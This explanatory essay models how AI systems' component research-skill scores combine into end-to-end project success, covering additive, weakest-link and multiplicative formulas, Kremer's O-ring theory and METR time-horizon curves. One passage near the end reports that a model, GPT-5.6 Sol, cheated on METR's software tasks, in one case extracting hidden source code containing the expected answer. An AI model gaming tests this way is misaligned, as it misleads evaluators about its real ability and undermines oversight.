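# How component-skill scores combine into end-to-end research ability

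## What component scores and end-to-end scores measure

Scientific research involves finding a question worth asking, reading what others have written about it, designing, building and running an experiment, interpreting the results and writing them up. Developers and academic groups now test artificial intelligence (AI) systems on each of these skills separately, and some also give a system a whole project and grade its output. If a system scores well on each skill, how well will it do research?

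The answer matters for forecasts of how soon AI could automate AI research, because many measurements cover only parts of the job. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI and showed them tests, then under development, of implementing and debugging code. Six predicted that a system able to pass such tests could automate a significant part of AI research. The other two were doubtful because they thought research depends on harder, more open-ended tasks.

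### Parts, wholes and the systems that attempt them

A small machine learning project might test whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model answer questions more accurately. A *component skill* is one separable ability that the project needs, such as choosing what to compare or reading a table of results correctly. A *component score* is the result of a test that isolates one such skill and supplies good inputs. For example, the tester might give the system finished results from twenty training runs and check whether it draws the right conclusion.

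An *end-to-end score* is a system's measured result on the whole project. The tester provides the question and the data, and the system must work from its own earlier outputs. If its code removed the wrong documents, it will analyse the wrong runs.

Testers decide what counts as a component. Owen's interviewees described work in six areas (creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work), and he put writing and debugging code under design. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a test suite built at the Allen Institute for AI, has four categories: literature understanding, code and execution, data analysis, and end-to-end discovery. The taxonomy in *ARE-bench* (2026) is much finer, with separate entries for selecting an evaluation metric, implementing it, and installing the software that a project depends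 on. No level of detail is obviously right, which complicates averaging, since three narrow coding tests count three times where one broad test would count once.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. According to *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026), most data science benchmarks cover individual parts of the work. The paper's own benchmark consists of 40 complete projects.

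The system being tested is usually an *agent*, a language model that can use tools and see the results. ReAct, the simplest agent in AstaBench, runs the model in a loop. The model receives the task, writes some reasoning, and requests a tool, for example to run a piece of Python. It then receives the output along with everything that came before, and keeps reasoning and using tools until it submits an answer.

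The software that runs this loop is called the *scaffold*, or harness, and it can do more than loop. In Asta Panda, another agent in the suite, the model first writes a plan. For each step, it then writes code, runs it and reflects on the outcome, and it replans after too many failures. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, Panda scored 68 out of 100 on the suite's harder end-to-end projects and ReAct scored 39, though Panda cost about seventeen times as much per project. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. If a component score and an end-to-end score come from different scaffolds, comparing them mixes the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the task.

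Whole projects rarely have a single right answer, so testers grade them with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the task. For the duplicates project, the criteria might include whether the system trained a comparison model on the unfiltered data and whether it repeated each run with different random seeds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), who entered their own agent on AstaBench's harder set, describe the set's grading in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*. Each project has between 8 and 17 required items. A separate language model reads the agent's report, code and output files together and marks each item as met or unmet, so a claim in the report gets no credit if the code does not support it.

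### Probability, quality and speed

A "score" can mean a probability of success, a level of quality, or a speed. The difference matters when someone combines several scores into one.

A probability comes from repeated attempts that each end in a pass or a fail. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, gave coding agents the stages of an analysis of fly behaviour and recorded passes and fails over three trials of each task. (They also gave a task-specific score, which separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt.)

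*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took agents through a project based on a published paper and had a judging model rate each rubric item from 0 to 4. These ratings measure degrees of quality, so a 3 means that the work is fairly good, not that it succeeds three times in four.

Five of Owen's eight interviewees suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools, rather than how well an agent does alone.

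Success rates and speedups combine differently across the stages of a project. If all six stages of a project must succeed, and the stages fail independently, the project's chance of success is the product of the six stages' chances. Multiplying speedups gives the wrong answer, because a team that works twice as fast at all six stages finishes the project twice as fast, not 64 times as fast.

The problem is less obvious with quality ratings. Suppose one system gets 4 for design and 0 for analysis, while another gets 1 for each. The products are 0 and 1, so the second system is ahead. If the testers had numbered the same five grades from 1 to 5, the products would have been 5 and 4, and the first system would be ahead with no change in the research. The first system has the higher average under either numbering. But an average treats the distance from 0 to 1 as equal to the distance from 3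 to 4, and it lets an excellent design make up for a worthless analysis. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the result will be used.

### Finished steps and finished projects

Rubrics give two success rates. The *step completion rate* is the average share of a project's required steps that a system completes. The *full completion rate* is the share of projects in which it completes every required step.

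Suppose the duplicates project has six stages, and a system succeeds at them in component tests at the rates below. The rates are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Stage | What success means in the example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A question that the data and the budget can settle | 0.90 |
| Design | A comparison that isolates the effect of duplicates | 0.80 |
| Implementation | Code that removes the right documents and trains the models as planned | 0.95 |
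| Running | Training runs that finish and leave complete records | 0.90 |
| Analysis | A conclusion that the results support | 0.70 |
| Writing | A report that matches the code and the results | 0.90 |

Suppose the system attempts all six stages in each of 100 projects and that, for now, the rates carry over unchanged. It completes 90 + 80 + 95 + 90 + 70 + 90 = 515 of 600 stages, a step completion rate of about 86%. How many projects are sound from beginning to end?

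The 100 projects have 85 failed stages in total. If each failure is in a different project, 85 projects fail and the system finishes the other 15. If every failure at another stage is in one of the 30 projects whose analysis also failed, the system finishes 70. The step completion rate is 86% in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the system finishes 15 projects in 100 or 70.

The gap can be large. Li and colleagues report that their agent, Qiushi Engine, met 416 of 507 rubric items, or 82%, but completed 4 of 40 projects. (Averaged project by project, as the definition above requires, the 82% becomes 81.6%.) A score of 0.80 means that the judge found support for four fifths of the required pieces of work, and they warn against reading it as "80% quality".

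Partial credit of this sort can hide a failed project, because the pieces of a research project are not much use separately. An agent that never trains the comparison model on unfiltered data might still meet eleven of twelve items and score 92% without answering the research question.

Jiang and colleagues' overall score gives 30% of the weight to design and planning, 50% to carrying out the experiments, and 20% to analysis and writing. DeepScientist, an agent with a research workflow built into its scaffold, got zero for the quality of its results in all four evaluations (two runs, each judged by two models). Its overall score was still 37 out of 100, and the paper it wrote scored 47. The weights are defensible as a way of giving credit for good planning, but a reader can't tell from the overall score whether the paper's conclusions hold.

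The full completion rate is crude in the opposite direction, because a project that leaves out one secondary metric counts as a failure, the same as a project that never ran. Li and colleagues list gaps for Qiushi Engine that include missing repeat runs, missing ablation studies (reruns with one part of the method taken out) and trouble with external dependencies. An agent that cannot load a required model may lose the items for the evaluation, the statistical comparison and the ablation, but this is little evidence of how good its scientific judgement is.

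AstaBench's rubric items check whether the agent did the necessary work. An agent could run every comparison and test on the list and still reach a wrong finding by misreading the results, unless an item happens to cover that mistake.

### The same step inside a project

There are good reasons to doubt that component rates carry over into a project. Component tests use clean inputs. Someone testing analysis supplies results from a well-designed experiment, but in a project the analysis has to work with whatever the design, the code and the runs produced.

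Suppose the design in the duplicates project lacks a control of equal size, meaning a model trained on data with the same amount of text removed at random. The filtered model has then seen less text as well as fewer duplicates, and no analysis of the results can separate the two effects. A success rate of 0.70 at analysis, measured on good experiments, does not apply here. The best the agent can do is notice the problem and go back to the design.

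Jiang and colleagues tried to measure the difference. In their stagewise runs, each stage starts in a fresh workspace with documents that record what the original paper had produced up to that point. In their end-to-end runs, the agent builds on its own earlier work. The three agents tested in both modes scored about 21, 17 and 12 points higher, out of 100, in the stagewise runs. The comparison uses only one task, with two runs of each agent in each mode, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction was the same in every run under both judging models. Errors carried over from earlier stages probably don't explain the whole gap, because the published paper's plan may be better than one a competent agent would have made for itself.

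The same difference appears in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026), which evaluated models before and after further training on example workflows. After training, every model improved on a test that restored the correct history before each decision. But when the models had to build the history through their own decisions, nearly all the workflows that needed tools still failed. The first test measured the ability to predict a good next action from a correct history, which is narrower than the ability to produce that history.

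In a component test, the tester has also chosen the problem, narrowed its scope and decided what counts as a good answer. *ASI-Bench* (2026) observes that existing tests of advanced AI typically have predefined objectives and evaluation criteria. In a project, the agent has to notice for itself when a step is needed, for example that it is time to check the duplicate filter or that the last result looks too good.

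Horstmann and colleagues varied this directly when they set their agents the whole fly-behaviour pipeline. Their maximal prompt gives instructions for every stage, while their minimal prompt gives only the raw data and the scientific goal, so the agent must work out the stages. Even on single stages, they found that agents struggled most when the task had no criterion and the agent had to judge its own solution. While preparing the tasks, they also noticed that solutions tended to fall short when the prompts lacked success criteria, and that adding explicit metrics and target values let the agents monitor their own performance. A component score can therefore include some of the tester's judgement along with the agent's. The 0.80 for design in the example is the rate when someone has told the system to design an experiment, and it doesn't account for projects in which the system never identifies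 the need to redesign its experiment.

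## Additive, weakest-link and multiplicative models of research skill

Forecasting the success of whole projects from component scores requires choosing a rule for combining them. In the duplicates project, the success rates are 0.90 for the question, 0.80 for design, 0.95 for implementation, 0.90 for running, 0.70 for analysis and 0.90 for writing. We call these rates s₁ to s₆, or s₁ to sₙ for a project with n stages.

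### Three formulas

The *additive model* is a weighted average of the component scores:

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is 0.858, the same as the step completion rate. Strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, so under equal weights a system that loses ten points on analysis and gains ten on writing has the same overall score as before.

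The *weakest-link model* uses only the lowest score:

W = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

In the weakest-link model, the lowest component score sets the result, which here is 0.70, for analysis. The other five scores make no difference as long as they stay above it. Economists apply the same idea to production chains. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes how a problem at any point in a chain can reduce output.

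In the *multiplicative model*, the scores are factors of a product:

M = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

The multiplicative model gives 0.388. Out of 100 projects, the additive model predicts that 86 will be sound from beginning to end, the weakest-link model predicts 70, and the multiplicative model predicts 39. The figure of 86 can't be right if all six stages must succeed, because 30 projects already fail at analysis.

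The models also differ about which improvements are worth making.

| Change | Additive | Weakest-link | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.858 | 0.70 | 0.388 |
| Analysis rises from 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.499 |
| Implementation rises from 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.867 | 0.70 | 0.408 |

The change in analysis is four times as large as the change in implementation, so comparing gains per point is fairer. Under the additive model, a point gained at any stage adds a sixth of a point to the overall score, so a developer should pursue whichever points are easiest to gain. Under the weakest-link model, perfect code does not raise the overall score here. Better analysis raises it point for point until analysis reaches 0.80, where design becomes the weakest stage, so the second half of the improvement adds nothing.

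Under the multiplicative model, the gain from improving a stage is the increase in its rate times the product of the other five rates. Raising analysis by one point adds 0.55 of a point to the end-to-end rate, and raising implementation by one point adds 0.41. Improving the weakest stage always gives the largest gain per point, but improving another stage may give a larger gain for the same resources. If a point of implementation takes less than about three quarters of the resources that a point of analysis does, the developer should start with implementation, though it has only five points left to gain.

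In the multiplicative model, the value of better analysis also depends on the other skills. The improvement in the table adds 0.111 to the product, but it would add 0.058 if the code worked only half the time. Under the additive model, it adds 0.033 in both cases.

### Shockley's hurdles

The multiplicative model of research is older than AI benchmarks. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, wanted to explain why scientists differ so much in output. He counted publications and found that some people produced them at least fifty times as fast as others, a far larger difference than in how fast people run a mile or speak. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, revisited these distributions. In a typical one, more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years, and a very small group had written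 a large part of the papers.

Modest differences in ability could lead to a fiftyfold difference in output if their effects multiply. Shockley suggested that a scientist has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper, and that the rate of publishing is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each one. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an essay by an ecologist, reproduces his list of eight hurdles: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist in making changes. Someone 50% better than average at all eight would publish about 26 times as much as the average (1.5⁸). An advantage of about 63% at each hurdle would produce a fiftyfold difference.

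The shape of the distribution fits this explanation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent terms tends to follow a bell curve. If output is a product of many independent factors, its logarithm should therefore follow a bell curve, so most people should publish little and a few should publish a great deal. According to the essay, Shockley found this distribution.

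But other processes also produce a long tail. Readers who commented on the essay pointed to cumulative advantage, where early success brings money and collaborators, which bring more success. We can't use the skew alone to distinguish this explanation from Shockley's hurdles. Shockley was also explaining how many papers people publish, not the chance that one project is sound. Two of his hurdles, profiting from criticism and making changes, involve repairing work that was not good enough the first time.

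### Kremer's O-ring function

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the same mathematics to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others. The O-rings were components of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because they malfunctioned at the temperature at launch. Thousands of other components could not make up for them. Kremer's formula for a firm's expected output is

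E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker for each, and qᵢ is the skill of the worker at task i. The firm's capital, such as machines and buildings, is k, and the exponent α sets how strongly output responds to it. B is the output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. The product in brackets is the part that matters for research skill.

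Kremer defines q as the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker has a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product, that the worker always loses 5% of the value, or that half the time the worker makes a mistake that removes 10% of it. The formula treats these workers alike, but multiplying the q values gives a probability of success only when each q is a chance of perfect work.

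If skill halves in two of the tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, and capital is unchanged, Kremer's formula gives a 75% fall in output. If analysis and writing both halve in the duplicates project, the multiplicative score also falls by 75%, from 0.388 to 0.097, while the average falls only from 0.858 to 0.725.

Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single production chain. For example, two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good chef, and a restaurant that opens more kitchens with mediocre chefs only makes more mediocre meals. By the same reasoning, running a thousand copies of a system that is bad at analysis produces a thousand badly analysed projects.

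Some work is different. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds to Kremer's economy a "foolproof" sector in which two mediocre workers supply as much effective labour as one excellent worker. In the duplicates project, reading pairs of documents and marking obvious copies might be foolproof work, but choosing the comparison that isolates the effect of duplicates probably isn't.

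Kremer also addresses what counts as one task. In his example, waiting on a table can count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three smaller ones, from the order to the bill, each with a q of about 0.99. Either way, the product is about 0.97. Dividing a job into smaller tasks does not add opportunities for error, but a longer project with more to get wrong does.

The other two models don't have this property. If testers split analysis, at 0.70, into two steps with a success rate of 0.837 each, the product of all seven rates is still 0.388. But the equally weighted average rises from 0.858 to 0.875, and the minimum rises from 0.70 to 0.80, although the system hasn't changed. This is an advantage of the multiplicative model if the testers' list of components is somewhat arbitrary.

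### Between the average and the minimum

The average and the minimum are the two ends of a family of formulas that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

C = (w₁s₁^ρ + w₂s₂^ρ + … + wₙsₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) can be any number up to 1. It fixes the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). For the duplicates project, with equal weights, the family gives these values:

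| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | Average | 0.858 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | Geometric mean | 0.854 |
| −1 | 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 0.849 |
| −10 | 0.09 | (no common name) | 0.801 |
| Approaching minus infinity | 0 | Minimum | 0.700 |

The *geometric mean* is the sixth root of the product of the six rates. If the number of stages is fixed, it ranks systems exactly as the product does, because a larger product has a larger sixth root. Here the geometric mean is 0.854, which is the success rate that six equally reliable stages would each need to give 0.388 overall. Anyone who mistakes 0.854 for the chance of finishing a project will expect more than twice as many sound projects as the multiplicative model predicts.

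Ranking projects by product can give a different order from ranking them by geometric mean when the projects differ in length. A ten-stage project with a geometric mean of 0.90 has a product of 0.349, which is lower than 0.388 even though its geometric mean is higher.

The family suits the view that research skills make up for each other a little, but far from completely. Its weakness is that it applies the same elasticity to every pair of skills. Skill in running experiments and skill in implementation may substitute for each other a good deal, since a good programmer can often rescue a failing job, but good writing can't make up for a missing control. Economists handle this by nesting one formula inside another, so that substitution is easy within a group of skills and difficult between groups.

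### The argument for multiplying

The multiplicative model calculates the chance of a sound project as the product of the success rates at each stage. This is correct if every stage is necessary, a failure at any stage ruins the project, failures at different stages are independent, the system attempts each stage only once, and the component rates carry over into the project. Any disagreement with the formula therefore has to be about these assumptions.

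Some projects don't need every stage. If another program will use the result and nobody needs a report, writing drops out and the product rises from 0.388 to 0.431. Some stages also have alternatives, such as using published training runs that might answer the question when the system's own runs fail. Readers who commented on *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* similarly noted that a collaborator can clear a hurdle for you. The product can also be too high, if the list leaves out a necessary step. One of the commenters pointed out that the hurdle "ability to work on it" contains several more, such as getting funding and setting up the right experiment, and each could be zero.

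Failure often destroys only part of a project's value. Kremer's first example is the shuttle, but his next is clothing with slight imperfections, which sells at half price. If a badly written report keeps half of a project's value, the factor for writing rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and the product becomes 0.409. The product is then the expected share of the project's full value, not the probability that the project is sound. Neither this product nor the earlier one accounts for a wrong result that other people believe, which may be worse than no result.

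Kremer assumes that different workers make their mistakes independently, but independence is doubtful when one model does all the work. A model that misunderstands the question may design the wrong comparison and then analyse it wrongly for the same reason. Its failures are then concentrated in the same projects, so more projects succeed than the product of the stage success rates predicts. Multiplying would still be exact if each rate came from projects in which all the earlier stages had succeeded, but component tests don't measure that.

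Researchers also often repeat steps. In one of Kremer's variants, workers inspect a product between stages, as when Rembrandt checked an assistant's figure before painting the face and hands. Inspection prevents further work on a spoiled canvas but doesn't save the canvas. A second attempt raises the chance of success, as does a backup pilot in an aeroplane, an example Kremer mentions. If the system analyses the duplicates data twice, independently, and something reliably picks out a correct analysis when there is one, the success rate for analysis rises from 0.70 to 0.91 and the product rises to 0.504. A crashed training run is easy to notice and restart, but picking out a correct analysis may take as much skill as doing the analysis.

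The product of the component scores is not a safe lower bound on end-to-end ability, because missing steps make it too high, even though shared failures and second attempts make it too low.

### Hard cases

Suppose a researcher has a brilliant idea but writes mediocre code. Under the additive model the idea makes up for the code, while under the weakest-link model the idea is irrelevant. The outcome depends largely on what is wrong with the code. Slow, untidy code may still remove the right documents nearly every time, but code that often removes the wrong ones will usually leave even a good question unanswered.

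Brilliance also raises the value of succeeding, which, unlike a success rate, can exceed 1. An idea worth ten ordinary findings, with a 0.30 chance of sound execution, has an expected value of 3, while a routine idea with a 0.90 chance has an expected value of 0.9. So a very good idea can make up for poor execution even in a multiplicative formula, provided that the execution sometimes works. If the project fails, someone with better code may still pick up the idea.

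If no component test measures whether a question was worth asking, no way of combining the scores can account for it. In the duplicates example, a question succeeds if the data and the budget can settle it, and many worthless questions meet that standard. A flawless study of such a question would score 1 under all three models. If the question test also measured worth, the study would score 0 for the question and 1 for everything else, so its average would be 0.833 and its minimum and product would both be 0.

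A good editor can partly compensate for a weak writer. If the writer produces an accurate report only 40% of the time, the product for the duplicates project is 0.172. An editor who raises that 40% to 90% restores the product to 0.388. This is the nested arrangement described above, in which writer and editor substitute for each other within a stage that remains necessary. If the editor is a person and the writer is an AI system, 0.388 is the score for the pair. An editor who sees only the text can improve the sentences but can't check them against the code.

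### Telling the models apart

Logarithms are useful for seeing where a multiplicative score comes from:

log M = log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log sₙ

For the duplicates project, the natural logarithms sum to −0.947. Analysis contributes −0.357, design −0.223 and implementation −0.051. Analysis accounts for about 38% of the total loss on the log scale.

Multiplicative and additive models are harder to tell apart because a multiplicative model is an additive model of the logarithms of the scores. If testers can renumber the component ratings freely, and the only evidence is which system did better overall, there is no way to tell whether the skills add or multiply. Distinguishing the models requires scores with a fixed meaning, such as a probability of success.

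Even then, most systems are not informative. These four have the same average:

| Success rates at the six stages | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.400 |
| The duplicates example | 0.858 | 0.70 | 0.388 |
| Five at 0.95, one at 0.40 | 0.858 | 0.40 | 0.310 |
| Five at 1.00, one at 0.15 | 0.858 | 0.15 | 0.150 |

The products for the first two systems differ by about one project in 100. With 40 projects per system, the standard error of a completion rate in this range is seven or eight percentage points, so a test of that size couldn't reliably separate the first system from the second, or the second from the third. Only a system with very uneven skills gives a clear answer, and such systems will be rare if those that are good at one research skill tend to be good at the others.

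Researchers who study educational tests have the same difficulty. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, compare two ways of modelling a problem that needs several skills. In a compensatory model, the chance of a correct answer rises with the sum of the skills. In a noncompensatory model, it is the product of the chances that each skill is sufficient. Their example is the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which a student can't solve without knowing about both fractions and equations.

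Earlier studies that they review generated artificial test results from the product model, then fitted both that model and the additive model to them. The two fitted almost equally well, especially when the skills were strongly correlated. But for learners who were strong in one skill and weak in the other, the additive model seriously underestimated the stronger skill. Real data can be even harder to work with. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) reports an attempt to fit a noncompensatory model to a physics test, which doubled the number of parameters and never converged.

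The closest comparison for AI systems concerns planning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave language models 1,040 symbolic planning problems and fitted several statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model that multiplied two abilities did best on two standard measures that weigh fit against the number of parameters. It also predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7% for both the additive model and a model with a single ability. The first ability was working out which actions are possible and what they change, and the second was working out which situations a plan can reach at all. Larger language models were better at the first but hardly better at the second, and a test like this needs that kind of uneven ability.

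This is weaker evidence for multiplication than it looks. In Huang and colleagues' additive formula, both abilities count equally on every problem, so their sum acts as a single ability and the model can't fit the data any better than the one-ability model. A fairer comparison would use an additive model in which some problems depend more on one ability and some on the other, like the compensatory model of Tamano and colleagues. The result is good evidence that one ability is not enough to describe these planners, but it doesn't show that two abilities multiply rather than add. The language models were also all openly available and had at most 27 billion parameters, and symbolic planning is very different from research.

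For research itself, the most direct test would be to improve one skill at two different levels of another and measure how many more whole projects succeed. In the duplicates project, for example, researchers could raise analysis from 0.70 to 0.90, once with design at 0.80 and once with design at 0.40. The additive model predicts a gain of 0.033 in both cases. The multiplicative model predicts a gain of 0.111 with the better design and 0.055 with the worse one, and the weakest-link model predicts 0.10 with the better design and no gain with the worse one.

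## From reliability per step to success on long tasks

The multiplicative model split the duplicates project into six stages, but each stage contains many smaller steps. To analyse the results, the system has to load the records, match each training run to its settings, compute the accuracies, choose a statistical test and so on. Suppose the analysis takes twenty such steps, all equally reliable. A system that gets each step right about 98.2% of the time would then fail about 30% of its analyses, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.70 for the stage (0.982²⁰ ≈ 0.70).

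### Chains of equal steps

When all the factors are equal, the product becomes a power. If a chain has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the failures are independent and nothing repairs them, then

P(success) = pⁿ

To find the longest chain that succeeds at some rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives 68.97, so the longest chain that succeeds at least half the time has 68 steps. For p = 0.999, the longest has 692 steps.

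| Success rate per step | Longest chain at 50% | Longest chain at 80% | Longest chain at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step reliability p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the longest chain a system can complete at even odds ten times as long, because the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so this chain has about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, and halving the failure rate doubles its length. A one-point gain adds far fewer steps when the system is unreliable. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 lengthens the chain from 34 steps to 68, but raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 leaves it at one step.

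On a project of fixed length, the same change looks like a sudden jump. With 500 steps, a system with a per-step reliability of 0.99 finishes fewer than 1 project in 100, while a system at 0.999 finishes about 61 in 100. A test of 100 single steps would hardly distinguish them, because the better system would probably have no failures and the worse one would also have a 37% chance of having none.

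### METR's time horizon

A real software task has no fixed number of steps, because the count depends on how finely one divides the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An AI system's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds on 50% of tasks.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. (For 21 tasks,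 researchers estimated the length.) Each AI agent then made about eight attempts at each task, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic because it is a logistic S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of time.

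The fitted horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for o3 (2025), doubling roughly every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

Since then, models have become too capable for the tasks to measure them well. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to estimate the upper end of the curve precisely.

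In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long.

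METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated, and The Decoder reports that METR trusts neither figure.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but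 models do worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### Ord's half-life

Why does success fall with length at all? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. The *hazard rate* is the chance of a fatal failure in the next unit of work, given none so far. If an agent has the same hazard rate in every minute of human time, its success rate is

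P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

This has the same form as pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps, and as radioactive decay, so h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's formula also predicts the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

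Ord found that exponential curves fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curves, with one parameter fewer. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. He also noted that the success rate of people who attempted METR's tasks fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25% for 12 hours, which is the figure for 6 hours.) People may be better than agents at repairing their errors, or the curve may mix people of different ability.

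### A hazard that seems to fall

A *Weibull curve* can test whether the hazard really is constant:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The extra parameter, k, sets how the hazard changes during a task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it might if early errors made later ones more likely.

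Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026 and found that the shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. This finding led Ord to accept, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February, that his constant hazard was probably wrong. The better fit alone did not persuade him, because the extra parameter was bound to improve it. The values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, with little change as models improved, and the value for people was about 0.37.

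The three curves below have the same 50% horizon. The Weibull curve has k = 0.6, and the log-logistic curve has β = 0.8, which is in the range that Kwa and colleagues' 80% horizons imply.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| 1/10 | 93.3% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35.0% | 36.5% |
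| 10 | 0.1% | 6.3% | 13.7% |

The Weibull curve predicts lower success rates than a constant hazard on short tasks and higher ones on long tasks. It is close to METR's log-logistic curve in the middle, and the two fit the data almost equally well, but they differ greatly at the ends. In the fits that Ord discusses, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, but Ord concluded that the horizons at that level are deeply uncertain.

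A falling hazard would be good news for long projects. It would suggest that agents fail mostly near the start, perhaps by misunderstanding the task, and will probably finish if they get past that point.

### Easy and hard tasks in the same curve

But each point on METR's curve is a different task, so the curve doesn't track an agent's progress through a single task. The tasks also differ in more than length.

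Suppose half the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The mix is the same at every task length, and the hazard is constant within each task.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% |
| 2 hours | 84.1% | 6.3% | 45.2% |
| 4 hours | 70.7% | 0.4% | 35.6% |
| 8 hours | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

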